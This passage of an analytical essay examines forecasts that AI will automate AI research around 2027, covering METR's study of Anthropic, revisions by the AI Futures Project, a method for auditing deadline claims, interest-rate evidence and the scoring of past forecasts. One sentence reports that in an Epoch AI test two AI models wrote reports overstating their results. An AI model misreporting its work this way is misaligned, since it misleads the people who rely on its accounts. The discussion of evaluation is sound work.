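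She then allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which happens sooner when research goes faster, and arrives at about 10. This means each researcher would have to work ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would get in one another's way.

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made people about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this closely matches her own estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the earlier surveys are a reason to agree.

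More cautious estimates of labour uplift do not lead to METR's result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies AI timelines, had privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all research labour. Under Cotra's assumptions, that would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.3 and overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would require a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Either AI helps researchers far more than careful outsiders believed, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or the test scores overstate progress.

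### From 2029 to 2027 in one year

The project had already been moving its dates earlier when METR's study appeared. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave as reasons new models, METR's revised measurements and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who had kept predicting early automation, both privately and publicly. The August update described the change since April as slight.

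| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | AC, median | Late 2029 | Not given | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC, median | Mid-2028 | Not given | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC, median | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR, median | About the end of 2028 | Later | Later |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

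The August medians were very uncertain. Lifland's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Less than three months later, both expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down by much. They named METR's study as the biggest single reason.

For the November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated dates in several ways:

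| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, assuming steady doubling | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
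| Use a simple model of the loop by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast an intelligence explosion could go | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Davidson's model, by contrast, gives superintelligence in about a year only if better software can sustain the loop without more computing power. The date from labour uplift relies on self-reports, which the forecasters think may be too optimistic. The two dates in the fourth row depend on whether those reports are accurate or whether AI's help began only within the past year.

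The method that uses task shares is easy to check roughly. AI finished 1% of tasks with only broad oversight in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through them passes 90% in January 2027 but approaches 100% only slowly. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest or the most important.

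Six methods point to 2027 or 2028, but their agreement is limited confirmation because they draw heavily on test scores, task shares and staff reports that all come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's internal measures exaggerate progress, several of the dates are too early. Mowshowitz worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

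### Whether to move the date or distrust the model

Three months before the November update, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. The forecasters responded by keeping only the runs that did reach 1.7 and taking the dates from those, which gave February 2027.

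Filtering is the correct method if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But a result this unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model and thought a speed-up this large had a 20% chance if the model was badly wrong. The model gave it a 4% chance, so the reader should now be only about 44% confident in the model (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and 0.032 / 0.072 ≈ 0.44). The 80% and 20% are invented, but any reader who already had doubts about the model should now have more.

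The surviving runs are also unusual. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is why SAR follows so soon. If the real speed-up had another source, such as AI that is unusually good at coding but still poor at choosing experiments, the predictions from those runs are wrong. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the predicted dates later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the surviving runs.

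The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They said the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine their main conclusions. METR's estimate of the speed-up could also be wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.2 or 1.3, the model's error is much smaller and the case for an earlier date is weaker.

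It is reasonable to move the forecast earlier because progress was faster than expected, and also to widen it in both directions because the model failed. February 2027 deserves the least weight of the dates in the table, because it relies both on METR's figure being right and on a model that the figure is evidence against. The forecasters' statement that SAR is likely sometime in 2027 is less precise and easier to defend.

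### Failed inventions and scarce computing power

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a harder part of the loop in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It let two AI models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

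Epoch's and METR's results are compatible, because AI can speed up research while people still supply the main ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Epoch's test is stronger evidence against SAR in early 2027, because a company would still need human researchers if AI can't invent such methods. But the test covers only one method, and the two models that had not seen that method are no longer the newest.

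OpenAI's agents help with some parts of AI research more than others. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This unevenness limits how much AI can speed up AI research, because people still have to do what AI can't. If AI speeds up half of a project tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

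Naam finds a similar contrast with the original *AI 2027* scenario. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. This gap is stronger evidence against using time horizons to estimate the date of AC than against the November forecasts, which start from the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic may also be well ahead of its rivals, but outsiders can't tell because, as Naam complains, it has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

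Computing power for experiments may be the most important limit. An AI can write code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the experiments still have to wait for chips, and some take weeks to run. Cotra's square root gives labour and computing power equal weight. If computing power mattered more, and software progress depended on the fourth root of labour, an overall speed-up of 1.7 would need a labour uplift of roughly 18 to 33 instead of 4 to 6. Nobody at Anthropic seems to claim that much, so if the 1.7 is right, computing power probably hasn't been such a tight limit so far.

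It could become one later, when the easy savings run out. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Whether bottlenecks will slow the loop is the most important question about it, and one of the hardest for outsiders to judge because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

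Critics of the *AI 2027* forecasts had earlier objected to the assumption that time horizons grow faster and faster. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. The starting measurement then has little effect on the date, though readers would naturally assume the forecast depends on it. One of the forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that disagreement about this assumption can produce vastly different predictions. They prefer coding uplift partly because it depends less on the assumption.

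Another critic pointed out that the project's own assessment in early 2026 put AI's uplift at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% came mostly from other measures, such as test scores and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The critic had the better argument at the time, because revenue is a reasonable sign that AI is useful, but uplift is what drives the loop. By November, the forecasters put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution had grown very quickly within the year, or the two assessments measured different things. One estimated how much AI helps people work, while the other relied mainly on how fast test scores rise.

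## Testing a deadline before it arrives

Nobody can yet score the forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027, but governments and companies have to decide before then whether to act on it. A reader can find many of the mistakes in a deadline claim while its date is still ahead. An audit has seven steps:

1. Find the first source of the date and read its exact wording.
2. Restate the claim with resolution criteria, the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has happened.
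3. Redo the arithmetic.
4. Change one assumption at a time and note how far the date moves.
5. Count the independent sources.
6. Ask what evidence is hidden and who gains if people believe the claim.
7. Write down what should be visible in three, six and twelve months if the claim is right.

### A countdown of 590 days

The Substack post *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026) is a useful example because it gives enough detail for others to check. It urges readers to donate, change careers and campaign because "we might only have 590 days until the arrival of AGI". It attributes the date, the end of 2027, to Daniel Kokotajlo.

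The arithmetic is right, since 590 days before 31 December 2027 is 20 May 2026, which agrees with the writer's remark that the end of 2027 was about 19 months away. The writer gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so he thought it three times as likely that the 590 days would pass without it. The date is not Kokotajlo's median, and the writer did not pick it as his own most likely date. The post gives the 25% shortly before the countdown, but anyone who repeats only the number of days leaves it out.

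The forecast comes from Kokotajlo and colleagues' update of 2 April 2026, seven weeks before the post. They use AGI to mean TED-AI, which has to match top experts only at cognitive tasks, whereas the post describes something "better than humans at nearly every task", which could include physical work such as plumbing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's January median for AGI was December 2030. The April update moved it about a year and a half earlier, so his median was around the middle of 2029 when the post appeared.

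In April 2026, one forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 31 December 2027. Two people betting on this forecast would have to agree on what "virtually all" means. They could, for example, name twenty professions now and appoint a panel to compare AI with leading practitioners in each.

The second row of the table assumes the median date instead of the 25% date, and each later row changes one more thing about that median.

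| Assumption | Countdown ends | Days from 20 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 25% date for AGI, as in the post | 31 December 2027 | 590 |
| His median for AGI | Mid-2029 | About 1,140 |
| His median for the Automated Coder instead of AGI | Mid-2028 | About 770 |
| His median for AGI as it stood in January | December 2030 | About 1,670 |
| Eli Lifland's median for AGI | Mid-2033 | About 2,600 |

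Kokotajlo's April revision alone moved his median by about 550 days, nearly the length of the countdown. A forecast that can shift that far in three months is too imprecise to justify counting down in single days.

A countdown also doesn't show changes in the forecast. On 10 November, with 416 of the 590 days left, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The deadline had become considerably more plausible since May, but the count would have fallen by one each day whatever the evidence showed.

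How long action takes also matters. Work on a law that takes 18 months would have had to start within 42 days of the post to finish in time. One of the writer's suggestions is to volunteer for a congressional candidate, but anyone elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027, less than a year before the countdown ends. That advice makes more sense in the three cases out of four where AGI comes later.

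Journalists have also confused different kinds of forecast dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the scenario's title came from Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028 when it appeared. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers later compared that most likely year with new results based on medians, which exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped. Some also mistook a date calculated with Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. The project admits that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

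### Counting the independent sources

The post adds that "another estimate" leaves 1,137 days, but doesn't name the source. Counted from 20 May 2026, those days end on 30 June 2029, exactly the middle of the year. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was also mid-2029, so the two countdowns probably come from different points on his forecast. A reader would naturally assume the second came from another expert.

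A project with many contributors can also look more unanimous than it is. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied some of the forecasts for *AI 2027*, put significant probability on "soon", but less than the AI Futures team did. Others on that team had later medians than Kokotajlo, so not everyone involved agreed on 2027.

Forecasters who really are different people may still rely on the same evidence. After METR published its study of Anthropic, many people, including the AI Futures Project, revised their timelines within two weeks. If METR overestimated the acceleration, all of them moved too far at once. Statisticians have a simple formula for the value of overlapping opinions:

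> effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation among AI forecasters, but an auditor can trace each date to the study, survey or trend behind it and count the distinct sources instead of the forecasters.

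### Ranges that can't all be right

Overconfidence in a forecast can be visible before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of contestants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. A reader who had no idea could have answered "0 to 100%" and been certain of being right.

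Most chose much narrower ranges, which conflicted so badly that at most half of them can contain the correct answer. For example, if five people answer "20 to 50%" and five answer "70 to 95%", no result can fall in both ranges, so at least five of the ten will be wrong. People who are rightly 90% confident should miss only about one time in ten.

Carlini (2025) found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expect AGI soon and among those who think AI is a fad. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini preferred another reader's answer of "$2 billion to $20 trillion". For the programming contest, some readers gave ranges that were entirely below the average human competitor, a level Carlini thought an existing model had probably already passed.

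Carlini's readers were volunteers with nothing at stake, and many may not have thought hard about what 90% means. The exercise also doesn't show which half is wrong. But anyone can apply the same check to published forecasts. In August, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's ranges for the Automated Coder overlapped by almost three years, so both could turn out to be right. But the critic's estimate that AGI has much less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2035 is incompatible with forecasts of a 35–65% chance before 2028, even allowing for different definitions. Readers can already tell that at least one side has badly misjudged the evidence, even if they can't tell which.

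### What insiders know and what they gain

Researchers at AI companies see how unreleased models perform, how much computing power the next training run will get, and whether their own work is going faster. Outsiders often can't check claims based on this information, as the redactions in METR's study show. These researchers may also own shares in their company, and their careers benefit if AI looks important.

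*Reflections on AI Timelines* argues that fear of AI can't be hype, because companies don't normally promote a product by suggesting it will kill everyone. This is somewhat persuasive when an employee warns of extinction, which invites regulation, but less persuasive for dates. A company that says it expects superintelligence in two years is also telling investors that its product will soon be extremely valuable.

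The same company can also have reasons to give both high and low estimates. Anthropic benefits from an impression of fast progress when it raises money, but its safety policy has a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, which makes a lower estimate more convenient. An auditor should therefore ask which way a speaker would be tempted to skew a particular number for a particular audience.

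Kokotajlo and colleagues give a good reason not to dismiss insiders altogether. They argue that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it would happen, so it must be some evidence for it that some researchers do expect it. They add that many other researchers have longer timelines.

How much an insider's prediction counts as evidence depends on how likely insiders would be to make it even if it were false. In an invented case, a reader gives early automation a 25% chance. Company researchers would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it were not, because optimism benefits them. Hearing the prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 33%. If the researchers made no such prediction, the estimate should fall to about 8%, because the absence of a prediction that everyone expected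 is strong evidence against early automation.

Mowshowitz complains that people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. He is right that giving company statements no weight was a mistake. But METR had less reason to exaggerate, so its agreement with Anthropic justified a larger change in forecasts than another statement from Anthropic would have. The agreement was still only partial confirmation, since much of METR's data came from Anthropic.

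Inside access helps more with some parts of a deadline claim than with others. An engineer at a leading AI company may know better than anyone outside how fast research is going this month, but can't observe from there whether governments will react in time or how soon employers will trust AI with important work. Colleagues also share information and assumptions, and people who think the technology is overrated are less likely to take the job.

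Outsiders have interests too. Campaigners and forecasting groups get attention and donations from early dates, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. An inconvenient revision is a useful sign that a forecaster reports what they think, though sincere forecasters can still be wrong. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his median forecast for AGI later at least three times in 2025, from 2027 to 2030, although an earlier date would have made a better story.

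### The interest-rate test

Investors risk money on the future, so some economists look to the bond market for evidence about AI deadlines. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone far richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill them. If many people believed either, they would save less or borrow more, and lenders could charge higher real (after-inflation) interest rates.

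In a standard economic model, the real rate is roughly a sum:

> real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly chance that money stops mattering

The factor γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people grow richer. Money would stop mattering if humans went extinct or if AI made everything abundant. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and show that they affect bond prices identically. The test could therefore show that investors expect one of these outcomes, but not which one.

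If investors saw a 10% chance that money would stop mattering within ten years, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 1.1 percentage points more per year. A 25% chance would add about 2.9 points, and a 50% chance about 7.2. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

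Real interest rates are no longer low. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid 2.95% above inflation on 6 December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If they would pay 2% above inflation without advanced AI, and investors' expectations of AI doom or bliss explained the entire difference, the implied chance of either within ten years would be about 9%. With a baseline of 1%, it would be about 17%. Nobody knows the baseline, but both figures are far below what people who count down to 2027 expect.

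AI may also have raised rates through ordinary borrowing. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year, against $108 billion in all of 2025. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which can raise rates whatever bond buyers think about AGI. Analysts also pointed to government deficits, solid growth and expected rate rises by central banks. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes the rise to expansionary fiscal policy and the erosion of policy credibility.

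A rise in real yields in November shows how hard the test is to interpret. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November, the day after METR's report, to 2.92% on 16 November, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports. Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) attributes that week's rise in yields to inflation data and comments from the Federal Reserve, but someone looking for confirmation could credit METR's report.

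Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate the effect of AI news from that of other news by averaging over many dates. Around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, US bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted at least 15 trading days. In their simple model, this means investors lowered their growth expectations or thought doom and bliss less likely.

It would be odd if the release of a better model made investors expect less from AI, and Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields need not mean pessimism about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory that growth from AI will raise rates, arguing that it need not because "economic growth" is not one thing.

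The bond market is decent evidence that few large investors are preparing for upheaval within a few years, but poor evidence that they have studied the possibility and rejected it. Even someone who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2028 needs savings for the other 75% of cases, and would then have to repay any loan. Most investors may also never have considered the question. *Divergent*, a newsletter post, cites a February 2026 poll in which nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

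Prediction markets add a named event and a date, because people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens by then. If a contract pays one dollar and costs 30 cents, traders as a group see a chance of roughly 30%. But prices are an unreliable guide to small probabilities when the payout is far off, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Two-year US government bonds paid 4.86% in early December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). On an exchange that pays no interest, a trader who sees a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would therefore pay at most about 92 cents for a contract on "no". The price of "yes" could stay near 8 cents because buying "no" at 92 cents would earn no more than the bonds.

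Prediction markets can't price extinction properly, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. They are more useful for earlier events that outsiders can verify, such as a test result or a company's announcement.

### What should be visible by the end of 2027

A deadline claim can be checked before the deadline arrives if the forecaster also wrote down intermediate predictions. *AI 2027* contained enough of them for Lifland and Kokotajlo to grade the scenario in February 2026, when they put progress at 65% of the predicted pace. That grade depended on how they averaged, since averaging individual predictions rather than categories of prediction gave 75%. By July, new data had raised their figure from 65% to a preliminary 75%. At that pace, the scenario's events would be complete around the end of 2028 instead of mid-2029.

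A good sign to watch is one that would look different if the claim were wrong. The next table applies this test to the date in the 590-day countdown, starting from December 2026. The time horizons extend METR's November figure of 27 hours at two rates. The last column lists other signs that would support the prediction of AGI by the end of 2027.

| Date | Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Other signs that AGI is on course for 2027 |
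|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 53 hours | 38 hours | AI finishes more than half of Anthropic's research tasks with only broad oversight, up from 26% in August 2026 |
| June 2027 | 94 hours | 51 hours | A leading company stops hiring programmers because it no longer needs them |
| December 2027 | About 300 hours | 93 hours | AI invents training methods as good as unseen human ones, and expert reviewers accept its open-ended research |

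The time horizon is of little use in March, because 53 and 38 hours both fall well within METR's usual margin of error. By December the horizons predicted by the two rates differ by a factor of three, but the deadline has almost arrived. The signs for June are more useful. If leading companies still depend on human programmers in June 2027, AI would have to go from that to matching top experts at virtually everything in about six months. A reader who sees that should sharply lower their probability of AGI by the end of 2027.

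## Scoring forecasts of AI progress against what happened

On 31 December 2027, someone will have to decide whether AGI arrived within the 590-day countdown. Forecasters call this decision resolution, and they can't score a forecast without it. Resolution is easy if the question concerns a score on a public test, and much harder if it concerns AI that matches top experts at "virtually all" tasks.

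### From an outcome to a score

Sempere (2023) observes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasting seems to work best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for a subject as vague as AI. Sempere credits CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, with a partial remedy. Forecasters answer several overlapping questions about the same idea, such as one for each of three definitions of AGI, and combine the answers into an index. One badly chosen definition is less likely to make the index wrong, but the index takes more work to produce.

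The usual measure of accuracy for a single forecast is the Brier score:

> Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, experts in 2022 gave a 21.4% chance to the result that AI later achieved on MATH, a test of school competition problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* That forecast scores (0.214 − 1)², or 0.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Some publications also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score and would make this one 1.24.

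When the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, 0.20 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

However, the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, which forecasters often give to early dates for AGI. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 2% scores 0.96 and one who gave it 8% scores 0.85, although the second thought it four times as likely. A logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, separates the two more clearly and is infinitely bad for anyone who gave 0% to an event that happens.

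Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions for the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. If those probabilities are right, about four of the first five should come true and about one of the second five. But almost any result would be compatible with good calibration. If the events are independent, all five of the 80% predictions will come true a third of the time, and three or fewer will come true a quarter of the time.

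### The 2022 tournament

The experts' 21.4% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute's report on the results. Of the 172 questions, 38 had an answer by mid-2025.

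Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. On AI, though, both expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off:

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
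|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The four results are related, because better language models do better on all four. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities. Even if the four always occurred together, the chance could be no higher than the smallest of those probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. Four related results can't establish how badly calibrated either group was, but it is hard to attribute the superforecasters' errors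 to bad luck.

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' median was 60 times the true amount.

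Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This gives some support to forecasters who extend the trend in METR's time horizons, though the rule may be less reliable over ten years than over three.

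Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in 2021. That year, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which he asked superforecasters to predict AI test scores for June 2022. They expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

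Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than theirs. He forecast again in 2022, and a year later the actual scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted ranges, close to the middle. The superforecasters kept underestimating the scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, ranks Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated in his experiment. His improvement suggests that specialists can learn from a large miss within a year, but it is one person's result on two tests.

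### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited readers to forecast the coming year. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change they expected, so 1 means the forecast was exactly right and anything above 1 means they expected too little change.

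| Question | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
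| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the trend, and others assumed companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores because of the scrutiny. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to more than 12 points.

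The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect in large part because of when the survey ran. OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards only had to predict a further rise of 16 points. People who make deadline claims usually have to forecast much further ahead, without such an announcement to correct them.

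Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

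The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Respondents were among the most optimistic AI forecasters, but they expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since the companies were already at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have raised the correct figure to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold.

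### LEAP's first forecasts

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected slower progress than AI Digest's readers did, and were less accurate. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says the best score at the end of that year was 53%.

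Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's readers had predicted the 40% score for the end of 2025 about half a year before Todd made that forecast. The forecasters with more impressive credentials and more recent information were therefore less accurate.

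The panel also underestimated other measures. Most members expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue was $225 billion, which now looks too high.

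On GDP and employment, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects by now, and there have been none.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also judged increases by percentage points gained rather than by proportional growth. On an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

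His review has the usual weaknesses of a retrospective. He chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own along with other people's, and in March 2025 he had published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But the individual figures are easy to check, and he includes the ones that make him look bad. AI has already beaten the forecasts for several questions that run to the end of 2026 or later, and those results can't reverse because a benchmark record can't fall.

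### A famous problem, 28 years early

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The question gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

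A median of 2054 does not mean the researchers thought 2026 impossible. If a researcher with that median expected the same risk every year, the chance of a solution within the first 21 months would be about 4%. Other groups did give probabilities, and they were not much higher:

| Who | When | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan McLau | For 2025 | 60% that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | 0.36 |
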